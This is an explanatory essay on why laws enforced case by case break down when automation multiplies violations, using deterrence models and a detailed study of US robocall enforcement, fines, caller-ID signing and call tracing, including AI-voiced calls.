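# How laws built for human-scale volume cope with machine-scale harms

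## Why a law can depend on violations being few

Most laws against everyday wrongs are enforced one case at a time. Somebody complains about a violation, an official or a court investigates, and if the complaint is upheld, the wrongdoer pays a fine or compensation. We can call this per-incident enforcement, meaning a legal process that needs a separate complaint, investigation or decision for each violation. Much of consumer protection, copyright and privacy law relies on it, and it can work well as long as investigators and decision-makers can keep up.

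Automation makes it hard for enforcement to keep up with violations, because a person with a computer and a cheap phone line can break a telemarketing law thousands of times in a day. Legislators have faced this problem repeatedly since the 1990s, including with robocalls, email spam and machine-sent copyright notices, and they now face it again with harms that people produce using AI. Often a statute's drafters assumed, without writing it down, that violations would be few. When that assumption fails, the law can stop working even though its wording hasn't changed.

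### One violation, from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a man mails letters telling people they have won a prize and must send a $20 processing fee to collect it, but the prize does not exist.

The law can reach the man only if a recipient detects the fraud, which some people who pay will never do. She then has to fill in a complaint form from the state's consumer office, and a clerk has to judge whether it describes anything unlawful. The letter gives only a post office box, so an investigator has to find out who rents it and whether the name is real. A lawyer writes up the case, the man gets a chance to answer, and a hearing officer decides. Once the man owes the state money, someone still has to find a bank account to collect it from.

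Each of these steps takes somebody's time. Suppose a case takes 60 hours of staff work from start to finish, and the office has four people who can each work 1,500 hours a year on cases. The office can then finish 100 cases a year. Victims also have to put in their own unpaid time, and many will sensibly decide that a $20 loss isn't worth it.

Cases also drop out between the violation and the penalty. The review *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses* describes punishment as a system of conditional probabilities, in which a later event can happen only if the earlier ones did. If detection, complaint, identification, decision and collection each succeed in 80% of the cases that reach that stage, only about a third of violations end in a paid fine (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

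### The expected penalty when capacity is fixed

Economists usually treat a would-be violator as someone comparing two sums of money. The legal scholar Harry Surden summarises the idea, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker's work of 1968, in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007): people break a law when they expect to gain more than they expect to lose. The expected loss is the probability of detection and conviction multiplied by the penalty. With p for that probability and F for the fine,

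expected penalty = p × F

It is tempting to think of p as something the state sets. But an office that can finish only C cases a year loses control of p once violations outnumber C. If N violations occur and the office picks among them at random, then

p = C / N (and p = 1 as long as N is no larger than C)

Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, give the example of a tax inspector who has promised to audit every return that claims more than $100,000 in deductions. The inspector cannot keep the promise in a year with unusually many such returns, because audits depend mainly on trained staff, and no agency can hire them at short notice. They point out that most formal models of enforcement had ignored this limit.

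In a hypothetical case, a thousand people could each gain $1,000 by breaking a rule. The fine is $5,000, and the state can punish 100 people a year.

| Violators in the year (N) | Chance of punishment (p) | Expected penalty | Gain minus expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | $5,000 | −$4,000 |
| 250 | 0.4 | $2,000 | −$1,000 |
| 500 | 0.2 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 750 | 0.13 | $667 | +$333 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | $500 | +$500 |

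With 100 violators, punishment is certain and the fine exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. With 1,000, the fine and the staff are the same, but the expected penalty falls to $500, half of what each violator gains. The tipping point is C × F divided by the gain per violator, here 100 × $5,000 / $1,000, or 500 violators. Above that number, violators together gain more than the $500,000 in fines the state can impose in a year, so violating pays on average.

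Below 500 violations, violators lose money and drop out, which raises the risk for those who remain. Above 500, newcomers join and lower every violator's risk. So under the same law, the number of violations can settle near zero or at a thousand.

The obvious fixes are to raise the fine or expand the office. Deterring all 1,000 people at once would take a fine above $10,000 or an office that handles more than 200 cases a year, and either seems feasible. If automation brings in a million violators instead, deterring them all would take a fine above $10 million or an office that handles more than 200,000 cases a year.

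Raising fines has another drawback when offences differ in severity. Someone who already faces the maximum penalty for a moderate offence has little reason not to commit a severe one. Bond and Hagerty find that when many people are offending and investigators are overstretched, some reduction in the penalty for the moderate offence always does more good than harm.

### Where the model fails

The arithmetic leaves a good deal out. It assumes that violators know the odds and care only about money, that all cases take equally long, and that the office picks its targets at random. It also assumes that the state can collect the fine, the assumption that matters most for automated harms.

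A violator is judgment-proof when he cannot pay in full what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) treats this as an important and realistic possibility for firms as well as individuals. In the example, a violator who owns $800 can lose at most $800, whatever penalty the statute sets. Even if he is certain to be punished, the punishment costs him less than the $1,000 he gains.

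Foreign and anonymous violators cause a different failure. A case against a violator abroad may stall at collection, and a case against an anonymous one stops at identification. Suppose investigators can identify only one violator in ten, and nobody knows beforehand which one it will be. Then p cannot rise above 0.1 even in a year with a single violation, and the expected penalty never exceeds $500. Violating is then profitable at every volume, so there is no tipping point. More caseworkers would not help unless they were also better at identifying violators.

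Real offenders may also calculate less well than the model assumes. In *When Brute Force Fails*, a study of crime control for the US Justice Department's research arm, Kleiman (2005) describes many offenders as impulsive and badly informed. He argues that quick, predictable punishment usually deters them better than severe punishment that comes late and at random. A company that sends unlawful messages for profit probably calculates more carefully than a street offender does, so the simple model may fit automated harms better than the crimes Kleiman had in mind.

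Lastly, each violator in the example commits only one violation, but machines let one person commit many. If the prize-letter man buys software and sends a million letters, a million people have cause to complain, but an investigator who finds him has only one person to stop. *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, by the law professors McKenna and Hartzog (2026), similarly argues that what lawmakers can do about billions of harms depends on whether 100 or a million bad actors cause them.

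### Enforcement swamping

In 1993, Mark Kleiman, a scholar of public policy, described a feedback loop he called enforcement swamping. When the capacity to punish is fixed, more violations lower each violator's risk of punishment, and the lower risk leads to more violations. Kleiman later compared offenders to prey animals that find safety in numbers.

In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he explained the mechanism to a general audience using the example of a classroom. In a quiet class, a boy who throws a spitball gets the teacher's full attention, and everyone learns that throwing spitballs gets them in trouble. In an unruly class, the teacher is busy breaking up a fight, so the spitball goes unpunished and everyone learns that they can get away with throwing one. The same children and teacher could become either kind of class,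 and an accident early in the year may decide which.

Kleiman and Beau Kilmer worked out what an enforcer can do about this in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009). Their argument uses a game with two players, Al and Bob. Complying with a rule costs each of them $10, and the penalty for breaking it is $15, but the enforcer can punish only one person per round. Al moves first. If he breaks the rule, Bob can comply for $10 or break it too and face an even chance of the $15 penalty, an expected cost of $7.50, so Bob breaks it. Al foresees this, which means his own expected cost is also $7.50, so he breaks the rule as well, and the enforcer punishes only one of the two violations.

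If the enforcer has the capacity to punish both men, both comply and nobody pays a penalty. More capacity can thus lead to less actual punishment. More surprisingly, the enforcer can get the same result without extra capacity by announcing that if both men break the rule, Al will pay. Al now faces a certain $15 penalty if he breaks the rule, so he complies. That leaves Bob as the only possible violator, so he complies too.

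Kleiman and Kilmer call the general strategy dynamic concentration. In the example of the 1,000 violators, the state would publish a numbered list instead of picking people at random. The first hundred people on it know they will be fined $5,000 if they violate the law, so they stop. The office can then turn to the next hundred, while the first group keeps complying because it is still at the top of the list. The office deters all 1,000 people in ten steps, though it could never have deterred them all at once.

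Kleiman conceded that the difficulty is making this work in practice. The people on the list have to know that they are on it. The review *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* stresses direct, personal warnings for this reason, and quotes an older description of deterrent threats as "a form of advertising". Enforcers also still need enough capacity. *Modeling the response of illicit drug markets to local enforcement* (1993), a mathematical study, found that focused enforcement controls dealing only above a certain threshold of resources, and that the gains from a crackdown can vanish quickly if the market is able to return. Some people will also find it unfair that Al is penalized for what Bob did too. For automated harms, though, the main difficulty is that a list needs names. A state that can warn a hundred known companies has no way to warn a hundred anonymous senders, or to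 stop them from coming back under new identities.

### The cost of acting by hand

Violations were few partly because people feared punishment, but for many wrongs the larger reason may be that committing them took too much work.

Surden calls such obstacles latent structural constraints. They are by-products of the state of technology, unlike a fence, which is a structural constraint that somebody built on purpose. His example is the private information, such as social security numbers, in public court files. Anyone was free to look for it, but a search meant travelling to the records office, asking a clerk for the files and reading through what could be thousands of pages. Hardly anyone searched on a large scale, so legislators had no reason to forbid it. When courts put searchable documents on public websites, people lost a protection they had relied on without any legislature voting to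 remove it.

Surden compares that loss to the repeal of a privacy statute, except that a repeal is visible and people can argue about it beforehand. A legal sanction makes people weigh a risk, while prohibitive effort keeps nearly everyone from acting. When a new technology removes the effort, the restraint can disappear almost at once.

In the worked example, suppose that breaking the rule by hand takes $1,200 worth of labour and brings in $1,000. Nobody breaks it, whatever the fine. The state may believe that its fine is deterring people, and may have set the size of its office on that belief. Once software cuts the labour to nearly nothing, all 1,000 people have a reason to try, and if most of them do so at the same time, the rule moves straight to the bad end of the table.

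Surden wrote about privacy, but he expected the same pattern in other areas, particularly intellectual property. He also noted that effort deters harmless uses along with harmful ones. The effort of searching paper files held back historians and journalists as well as identity thieves, so a legislature that replaces the lost obstacle with a rule can aim the rule more narrowly at the harmful use.

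### More of the same, or something different

So far, a thousand violations have been treated as a thousand times as bad as one. McKenna and Hartzog call this view "scale is more", meaning that the same kinds of harm grow with the amount of an activity, though not necessarily linearly. They contrast it with "scale is different", where new kinds of effects appear beyond a certain amount. Herd immunity is their model case. It does not exist for any single patient and appears only past a threshold, so vaccinating 80 per cent of the people required does not give a population 80 per cent of herd immunity.

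They list four ways in which scale can change a problem.

- It can change who is affected. A company that collects enough people's data can draw conclusions about others who never gave it any.
- It can create problems that small numbers do not have. A few delivery robots on a pavement are an annoyance, but enough of them change what it is like to walk in a neighbourhood.
- It can upset earlier judgements about costs and benefits. One manipulative "I agree" button looks trivial until people meet such buttons everywhere.
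- It can change which remedies work. Private lawsuits over single false statements seem futile once machines turn out misinformation automatically.

Enforcement swamping fits the last of these, though not very neatly. McKenna and Hartzog say that "scale is different" refers to the effects of an activity and not merely to the legal response. In the worked example, each violation does the same harm at any volume, and only the response fails. A law can therefore fail even when the harm is, in their terms, just more. They classify machine-sent copyright notices the same way, since the cost of handling each notice pushes platforms toward automated systems that also block lawful uses.

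If the harm is only more of the same, restoring the old odds of punishment would in principle be a sufficient remedy, but if it is different in kind, even perfect enforcement of individual claims would miss part of it. McKenna and Hartzog note that class actions add up their members' losses but need not address effects on anyone else.

They also warn that considering scale does not necessarily justify more regulation. It may affect how to regulate, and may even suggest regulating less. A rare kind of misconduct catches its victims unprepared, but when it becomes common, people and companies have a reason to build defences, which can make each instance less harmful. Even so, the article's own proposals mostly favour earlier and more precautionary intervention.

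### Acting before the harm, or through someone else

If a state cannot punish violators one by one fast enough, it can try to prevent violations or put pressure on someone other than the violator.

Prevention by rule, or ex ante control, acts before or during the harmful act. Surden's example is speeding. Drivers can break a speed limit and risk a fine later, but a car with a built-in limiter set at, say, 100 miles an hour cannot go faster than that. Punishing each speeder takes a police officer and some paperwork, whereas the cost of the limiters depends on the number of cars, not on how often drivers try to speed.

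In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) compares making people pay for harm afterwards with regulating their conduct in advance. He argues that the choice depends on whether the private party or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm, whether the party might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. When automated harms come from anonymous or penniless violators, those violators may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay, and both problems count heavily against relying on later liability.

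However, regulation can suffer because the authority has to write its rule without knowing every situation. A speed limiter, for example, also slows a driver who is rushing someone to hospital. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell shows that neither liability nor regulation alone brings risk down to the right level, and that using both is generally better. Ex ante rules can also run into limits on enforcement capacity. A speed limiter enforces itself, but a rule that every restaurant must keep its kitchen clean needs inspectors, who can fall behind.

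The other route is through gatekeepers, companies that can stop a violation by withholding a service the violator needs. The theory comes mainly from Reinier Kraakman, a professor of corporate law. His *Gatekeepers* (1986) defines gatekeeper liability as liability on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. The man with the prize letters needs a bank to clear his victims' $20 cheques. If the law makes the bank liable for clearing them once it has reason to suspect fraud, the bank will probably close his account, and he will immediately be unable to collect money from any of the letters he has sent. If a thousand such men use five banks, the state has only five companies to watch, and each has an address and money to lose.

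Online, the natural candidates for gatekeepers are the firms that carry, host or index other people's content, as Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006) describes. In *The New Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Rory Van Loo sees gatekeeping as a promising tool for regulators short of resources, but warns that badly designed schemes could give large firms a kind of unaccountable policing power. If a bank is liable for clearing a bad cheque but not for turning away an honest customer, it will turn away some honest customers.

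Gatekeeper liability is also hard to justify on cost. According to *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, it makes sense only where adding it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, which depends on many conditions that are hard to establish. The essay deals with corporate misconduct, where the state can usually find and sue the company itself. Gatekeeper liability is easier to justify where violators are anonymous or have no money, because direct liability does little to deter them.

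Gatekeepers still have to be hard to avoid. In a later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, Kraakman (1998) wrote that how well the strategy works against deliberate wrongdoing depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can get around the honest gatekeepers. If four of the five banks close the man's account, he takes his cheques to the fifth.

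## Robocalls: the ban and the fines

A robocall is a phone call that plays a recorded or computer-generated voice, usually to a number that a machine has dialled. Under the main American law against unwanted robocalls, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, agencies fine callers one at a time, and recipients can sue over individual calls. Americans still receive about four billion robocalls a month, many of them illegal.

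### What the law bans

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the detailed rules under the Act, describes the ban in its *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025). Nobody may call a home with an artificial or prerecorded voice without the consent of the person called. For mobile phones, the ban also covers calls made without consent using an autodialer, which the Act defines as a machine able to generate numbers and dial them. Emergency calls are exempt, and the FCC has added other exemptions.

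The consent a caller needs depends on the message. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), a company must have written permission before it plays a recorded advertisement. Looser rules apply to a pharmacy's reminder or a school's closure notice. The FCC treats text messages as calls.

In 2003 the government added the National Do Not Call Registry, a free list for people who don't want sales calls, run by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. Once someone signs up, telemarketers have 31 days to stop calling unless they have written permission or an existing business relationship with the person. This applies to calls from live salespeople as well as recorded ones. The registry held more than 258 million numbers by late 2025, according to the law firm Orrick (2026), but it protects them only from callers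 who choose to check it.

Both agencies can seek civil penalties, and states have some enforcement powers. Recipients can sue for damages of $500 to $1,500 per call. A person can sue for breaches of the registry rules after receiving more than one call from the same company within a year.

### Cheap calls and hidden callers

In 1991 two obstacles helped the law along. Calls cost money, and a phone company could usually tell who had made them.

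Half a century ago, a long-distance call within the United States cost 25 to 50 cents a minute, according to the FCC, and phone companies rounded up to the next full minute. Wholesale rates for calling American mobile phones are now below one cent a minute from almost anywhere in the world, and some providers bill in six-second steps. A million calls that people hang up on within six seconds would have cost at least $250,000 at the old rate, but now cost less than $1,000. A swindler who got $500 from one person in every 100,000 he called would take in $5,000 from a million calls. That would have left him with a heavy loss at the old rate, but would earn him a good profit now.

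The price of a call had been a latent structural constraint in Surden's sense, and it largely disappeared without any change in the law.

Internet calling also made callers harder to find. A caller can display a false number, a practice called spoofing, and often picks one that looks local to the person answering. Congress banned spoofing with intent to defraud or cause harm in the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, but investigators must find the caller to enforce the ban. Robocallers, including American ones, route calls through foreign internet phone companies, some of which consist of little more than rented servers and a virtual office. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 90% of all robocalls appear to start inside the United States, but that a "significant proportion, if not the majority" of illegal ones start overseas.

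### How many calls

The usual robocall figures come from one company, YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app. It put the total for 2018 at nearly 48 billion, or about 4 billion a month. In April 2026 it counted 4.2 billion, around 13 for every person in the country. Monthly totals have varied in between but show little sign of a lasting decline.

YouMail's totals include lawful calls, although news reports sometimes describe them all as unwanted or illegal. *Robocalls fell sharply in January, but billions still reached U.S. consumers* (ConsumerAffairs, 2026) reports that notifications made up about 28% of the January 2026 total and payment reminders about 15%. The remaining 57% were telemarketing and scams, a category that includes both sales calls the customer agreed to and fraud. Other counts differ a good deal from YouMail's. Hiya, which makes a rival app, counted 26.3 billion unwanted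 calls to mobile phones in 2018.

Even the recent trend is unclear. The Independent reported in late 2025 that spam robocalls were rising, while YouMail's totals for the last months of that year were among the lowest in years. Both could be right, since YouMail's figures imply about 4.7 billion calls in January 2025, and the total for the year may have been high even though its last months were low.

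### From proposed fine to payment

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters got calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, who was responsible for the calls, had paid someone $150 to make the recording. The calls displayed the phone number of a local political figure who was not involved.

The FCC's procedure starts with a notice that sets out the alleged facts and proposes a fine. Kramer's notice, issued in May 2024, proposed $6 million. The accused can reply in writing, after which the commission decides whether to issue a formal fine, called a forfeiture order. It issued Kramer's in September. The FCC cannot go to court to collect, so it refers unpaid fines to the Justice Department, as it did with Kramer's in December. The department may then sue within five years of the date of the order,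 but even if it wins, the money still has to be collected.

This case moved quickly by the FCC's standards. Another order, from 2020, did not reach the Justice Department until March 2023, when more than two of the five years had passed.

Orders are also rare. The FCC issued two for robocalls and related violations in 2020, two in 2021, none in 2022 and three in 2023, according to agency reports quoted in Commsrisk's *FCC Withheld Data from 2024 Robocall Report to US Government*, a hostile but well-documented post on a trade blog. Kramer's was the only one in 2024. The FCC lists all eight among the unpaid fines it has referred to the Justice Department. The department actively pursued two of the nine cases the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023.

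The sums announced and the sums received are far apart.

| Agency and period | Fines or judgments | Money collected |
|---|---|---|
| FCC, 2015 to early 2019 | $208.4 million | $6,790 |
| FTC, 2004 to early 2019 | $1.5 billion | $121 million |
| FCC, 2023 | more than $600 million | none |
| FCC, 2024 | $6 million | none |

The figures up to 2019 come from a Wall Street Journal investigation, carried by Fox News as *The FCC Has Fined Robocallers $208 Million. It's Collected $6,790*. The FCC collected about three cents of every $1,000 in fines. The commission's chair gave the 2023 total in letters to senators (FCC, 2023).

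Court judgments don't guarantee payment either. In 2024 a federal court ordered an Idaho man to pay $9.9 million for thousands of spoofed robocalls. The Congressional Research Service describes the money as recovered, but the FCC told Congress that the government had collected no robocall penalties that year, so he had apparently not yet paid. A company that had helped deliver billions of illegal robocalls agreed to a $10 million penalty, which the government suspended because the company couldn't pay.

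Even a fine collected in full would address only a small fraction of robocalls. Techdirt's *Just $6,790 Of $208 Million In Robocall Fines Have Been Collected* (2019) mentions a $120 million fine against a man who made up to 98 million calls in three months. That is up to about 33 million a month, less than 1% of the 4.9 billion robocalls made nationally in February 2019.

Many people in the field blame the Justice Department. A lawyer for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the head of the phone industry's call-tracing group both did so at a Senate hearing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Agencies Need to do More on Robocalls, Senate Hears*. Senator Ben Ray Luján introduced a bill in March 2025 to let the FCC enforce its own fines. That would remove one bottleneck, but the FTC's record suggests the gain might be modest. The FTC collected only about 8% of its $1.5 billion, even though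 that sum consisted largely of court judgments. Some robocallers have no money, and others can't be found.

### Fines that bind nobody until a trial

In June 2026 the Supreme Court confirmed that an FCC fine does little by itself. The case concerned customers' location data rather than robocalls. The FCC had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million over how they handled that data. Both companies paid, then argued that the Constitution entitled them to a jury before the government could punish them. They relied on *SEC v. Jarkesy*, a 2024 decision that stopped the securities regulator from imposing fraud penalties through in-house proceedings.

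In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices held that an FCC fine does not violate the right to a jury because it creates no duty to pay. The FCC cannot seize assets, charge interest on an unpaid fine, or hold it against a company in other proceedings. The Justice Department may choose to sue, but it then has to prove the whole case from the beginning, and the defendant can dispute the FCC's reading of the law as well as its facts. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed about the jury but dissented because he would have refunded the companies, which had paid believing they had to.

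This changes little in practice for robocallers who were never going to pay. It does make clear that the FCC cannot issue fines in bulk the way a city issues parking tickets, which fall due unless the driver contests them. If a robocaller ignores an FCC fine, government lawyers still have to find him and sue before he has to pay, though he may lose by default if he ignores the lawsuit too. Congress probably couldn't solve this by making the fines payable at once, because the Court objected to penalties of that kind in *Jarkesy*. Congress could give the FCC its own trial lawyers, an option the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) raises, but each contested fine would still need a trial.

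The ruling may matter more for companies that used to pay. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026), notes that few phone companies had ever refused to pay and waited to be sued. More of them may now do so. But the firm thinks the FCC keeps considerable leverage, because a company that must keep dealing with its regulator may prefer settling to years of proceedings.

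### Suits by the people called

Private lawsuits seem to get around the shortage of government lawyers, because if millions of recipients can sue, the capacity to punish should grow with the number of calls.

But a plaintiff needs a defendant she can identify, find and collect money from. Suppose a woman gets two illegal recorded calls, one from a solar-panel installer in her own state and one from a swindler abroad. The installer's message identifies the caller, as the Act requires, which gives her much of the evidence she needs. The swindler claims to be the tax office and displays a false number. If he calls again from a different number, she may not even be able to show that both of his calls came from the same source, which she must do to sue under the registry rules.

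She could try to have the call traced, but the FCC does not list individual recipients among the parties that usually start a trace through the industry's tracing group. If her lawyer is working for a share of the winnings, he will want a defendant who can pay. So private suits tend to target identifiable domestic companies, including some that made an honest mistake about consent, more than foreign fraudsters.

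The Supreme Court also narrowed the grounds for these suits in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). The Act defines an autodialer as equipment that can store or produce phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator". The FCC told senators that, under the Court's reading of that phrase, a sender can avoid the autodialer rule by using technology that dials from a list without generating random numbers.

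The decision did not change the separate ban on artificial and prerecorded voices, so ordinary robocalls are still illegal without consent. The decision mainly helps people who send mass texts or use a machine to dial calls for live salespeople. Automated texts rose from 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023, according to one industry estimate. The decision may have contributed, but scammers had other reasons to move to texting, and the registry rules still cover advertising texts.

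### When the voice is AI-generated

In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Act. A company that uses a synthetic voice to sell insurance by phone therefore needs written consent, and it must identify itself and offer a way to opt out. If it doesn't comply, states and recipients can sue.

The ruling leaves a fraudster's expected penalty about where it was. His calls were already illegal when he used a recording of a human voice. The ruling removes a possible defence, but that matters only if he appears in court. It doesn't make him easier to find or the fine easier to collect.

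As Commsrisk points out, the FCC fined Kramer for the false caller ID, although his case is often cited as a punishment for using AI. The 2009 law would have applied in the same way if he had hired an impressionist.

The ruling may also be vulnerable in court. The law firm HWG (2026) notes that courts no longer owe broad deference to an agency's interpretation of a statute, so a defendant in a collection suit can argue that the FCC misread the Act. A court may well agree that a synthetic voice is artificial, but the government could have to win that point in more than one case.

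The QUIET Act, a bill before Congress, would double the maximum penalty for certain violations in which the caller uses AI to impersonate someone. The increase would make no difference to callers who pay none of their fines.

In many phone scams, a recording finds the victims, and then a person has to talk them out of their money. AI may also remove the cost of paying that person. The FCC warns of AI-powered calls that mimic a real conversation. If those work well enough, one swindler could run far more calls at once.

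### Who does obey

Lawful businesses do respond to the Act. Many check a database of reassigned phone numbers before they call, because this protects them from liability if a number now belongs to someone who never agreed to be called. Most of the 2.6 million complaints to the registry in the 2025 fiscal year concerned illegal robocalls, not live telemarketing. This may be because ordinary telemarketers mostly respect the registry, but it could also be just because machines make more calls.

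Without the Act, there might be many more sales calls. Nobody can observe that alternative, but calling costs almost nothing, and it is hard to see what else would hold an ordinary company back. Critics who look only at collected fines miss this effect, because companies that comply don't pay any.

Complaints to the FCC have also fallen, from 333,146 in 2018 to 159,804 in 2024, according to *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* (In Compliance Magazine), which credits stepped-up enforcement. The evidence is weak. The 2024 figure is the sum of several categories, and the FCC warns that one complaint can appear in up to three of them. People may also have stopped complaining because it did no good, or because their phones now block more calls.

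The FTC also reports fewer robocall complaints than at their 2017 peak, and it too credits law enforcement. But according to Orrick's summary, most of the cases it cites are against internet phone companies and suppliers of dialling software rather than the people placing the calls.

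## Robocalls: authenticating callers and cutting off phone companies

Robocallers who can hide from the government still need phone companies to put their calls on the network. The TRACED Act, which became law in December 2019, redirected much of the effort against robocalls from the callers to these companies.

The Act strengthened the older approach. The FCC no longer has to warn a robocaller before proposing a fine, and now has four years to act on intentional violations instead of one or two. But the Act also required phone companies to authenticate caller ID, and required the FCC to designate one industry group to trace illegal calls. The FCC then added a public register of phone companies. If it removes a company from the register, other companies must refuse that company's calls.

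Phone companies are gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense, and there are far fewer of them than callers. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice proposing new rules, counts 471 million retail phone connections in the United States but only 10,872 companies in the register. But phone companies are less dependable gatekeepers than the banks in the prize-letter example, because almost anyone can start a small internet phone company, and some of these companies specialise in the short, high-volume calls that robocallers make.

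### One call through the signing system

The authentication system, STIR/SHAKEN, is meant to expose spoofing by having the caller's phone company vouch for the number displayed, much as email systems authenticate the domain a message comes from. Large phone companies had to adopt it by June 2021, and most smaller ones by 2022 or 2023.

When a dentist's office calls a patient, the office's phone company, known as the originating company, first chooses an attestation, a signed statement of how well it knows the caller and the caller's right to use the number.

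- An A means that the company knows the customer and knows she may use the number.
- A B means that it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed her right to the number.
- A C means that it can vouch for neither, for example because the call reached it from a foreign network.

The dentist gets an A, because the company itself assigned her the number. The company's equipment writes a short record containing the number, the attestation and the company's name, adds a digital signature, and attaches the record to the message that sets up the call. The record travels with the call, which may pass through several other companies. The patient's phone company uses a published key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the record. Based on the attestation and other signs, such as a burst of calls from the same number, its software delivers the call, labels it as likely spam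 or blocks it.

A scammer who displays a dentist's number should get at most a B-level attestation from his own phone company, because he can't show that the number is his.

Phone companies also need permission to sign calls. An industry board sets the conditions, and an administrator issues each approved company a token. The company uses the token to obtain the digital certificates it signs with. These certificates expire, and a company that loses its token cannot renew them.

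A valid signature shows which company signed the call and what it said about the caller, but not whether the company told the truth or what the call is for. The Congressional Research Service notes that the system examines only routing data, so it cannot tell whether a call is a scam or will use an AI voice. A scammer who rents a number under his real name may be entitled to an A-level attestation. The FCC (2025) has acknowledged that robocallers got around the system through internet phone companies with access to numbers.

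Originating phone companies also have a conflict of interest, because they grade the callers who pay them. Numeracle, a business that sells caller verification, told the FCC that these companies "are compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity".

### Tracing a call backwards

A signature identifies the company that signed the call, but many calls arrive unsigned. Investigators can follow these calls back from company to company, a process called traceback. The Industry Traceback Group, which a phone industry association set up in 2015, does this work.

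Suppose the maker of a call-blocking app sends the group a recording of a fake bank message. The group's staff decide whether the call looks unlawful and, if so, enter it in an online portal. The company that delivered the call looks up which company passed it the call and enters that company's name. The next company does the same, until the group reaches the originating company or can trace the call no further. The originating company must then investigate its customer and stop any illegal calls, for instance by closing the account.

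At first, officials needed a separate subpoena for every company in the chain. Since January 2024, companies have had to answer the group within 24 hours. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) says the group started 3,606 tracebacks in 2024. That is tiny compared with the number of robocalls made each month, but a robocaller plays the same message to huge numbers of people, so one traced call can expose a whole campaign.

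Tracebacks are still separate investigations, and someone has to act on the findings. The FCC can notify a phone company that it appears to be carrying illegal calls. If the company doesn't respond adequately, the FCC issues an initial order and then a final one. Thirty days after the final order, phone companies that deal with it directly must stop taking its calls. In April 2024 the FCC notified a company called Veriwave about tax-relief robocalls. Veriwave didn't answer, and the FCC issued the initial order three months later.

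### The New Hampshire calls

The calls that imitated President Biden in January 2024 carried valid signatures with an A, the highest attestation, from Lingo Telecom, the originating company. According to the FCC, Lingo should not have given them an A, because the displayed number belonged to someone other than its customer. A lower attestation might not have stopped the calls, because phone companies deliver many calls with a B or a C, but it would have made them more likely to be labelled as spam or blocked.

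Investigators traced the calls to Lingo and then to Lingo's customer, a Texas company called Life Corporation. Steve Kramer had commissioned the calls, and his role became public when the man he had paid to make the recording spoke to a reporter. Traceback can identify a phone company's customer, who may not be the person behind the calls.

The FCC notified Lingo on 6 February, about two weeks after the calls, and in May proposed to fine it $2 million. By late August Lingo had agreed to pay $1 million and to check more thoroughly what its customers told it. Kramer did not pay his own fine, and in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of state criminal charges. Lingo was probably much easier to penalize than Kramer because it had a business to protect and needed a good relationship with its regulator.

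### What signing has achieved

TransNexus, which sells robocall-prevention software to phone companies, measures how many calls still carry a signature when they reach its customers. The share rose from 38.4% in August 2025 (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2025*, 2025) to 54.8% a year later, the highest the company had recorded (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026). Despite this rapid progress, nearly half of these calls still arrive without a signature.

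Old equipment is a large part of the problem. Signatures travel only over internet-based phone networks, so they disappear when a call crosses an older link. TNS (2026), a company that sells call analysis and network upgrades, reports that 85% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025) raises the suspicion that some phone companies send calls over older links on purpose, to remove their own names from the calls.

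When a signature does arrive, the attestation is a useful but weak indicator of whether the call is a robocall. In August 2026 TransNexus identified 1.6% of calls with an A as robocalls, compared with 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. But A is by far the most common attestation, so these figures imply that about four in ten signed robocalls had an A. The ten companies with the highest proportion of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed.

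Some of those A's may be correct, since a robocaller can have the right to use his number. Others come from fraud against the phone company. A scammer can use a SIM box, a device that holds many mobile SIM cards, to feed calls into a carrier's own network. TNS explains that these calls can then receive an A as if they came from ordinary customers.

The effect of signing on illegal calls is less clear. The Congressional Research Service reports that the system is "credited with" a fall of about 11% in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls from 2021 to 2022. The timing fits, since large carriers had to start signing in mid-2021. But better blocking or a shift to other kinds of fraud could also have caused the fall, and the Service says the effect on total robocalls is difficult to pinpoint.

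The FCC must report to Congress every three years on how well the system works. Before its 2025 report, the agency asked whether to start counting the system's effect on illegally spoofed calls, or on illegal robocalls in general, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The Congressional Research Service says the FCC's assessment still concentrates on the technology and finds that the system authenticates caller ID effectively when companies implement it as designed. That is a much narrower claim than saying the system stops robocalls. Many of the companies and groups that commented were more concerned with how the system works in practice. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* counts eight that complained about older links and five that complained about A's given wrongly.

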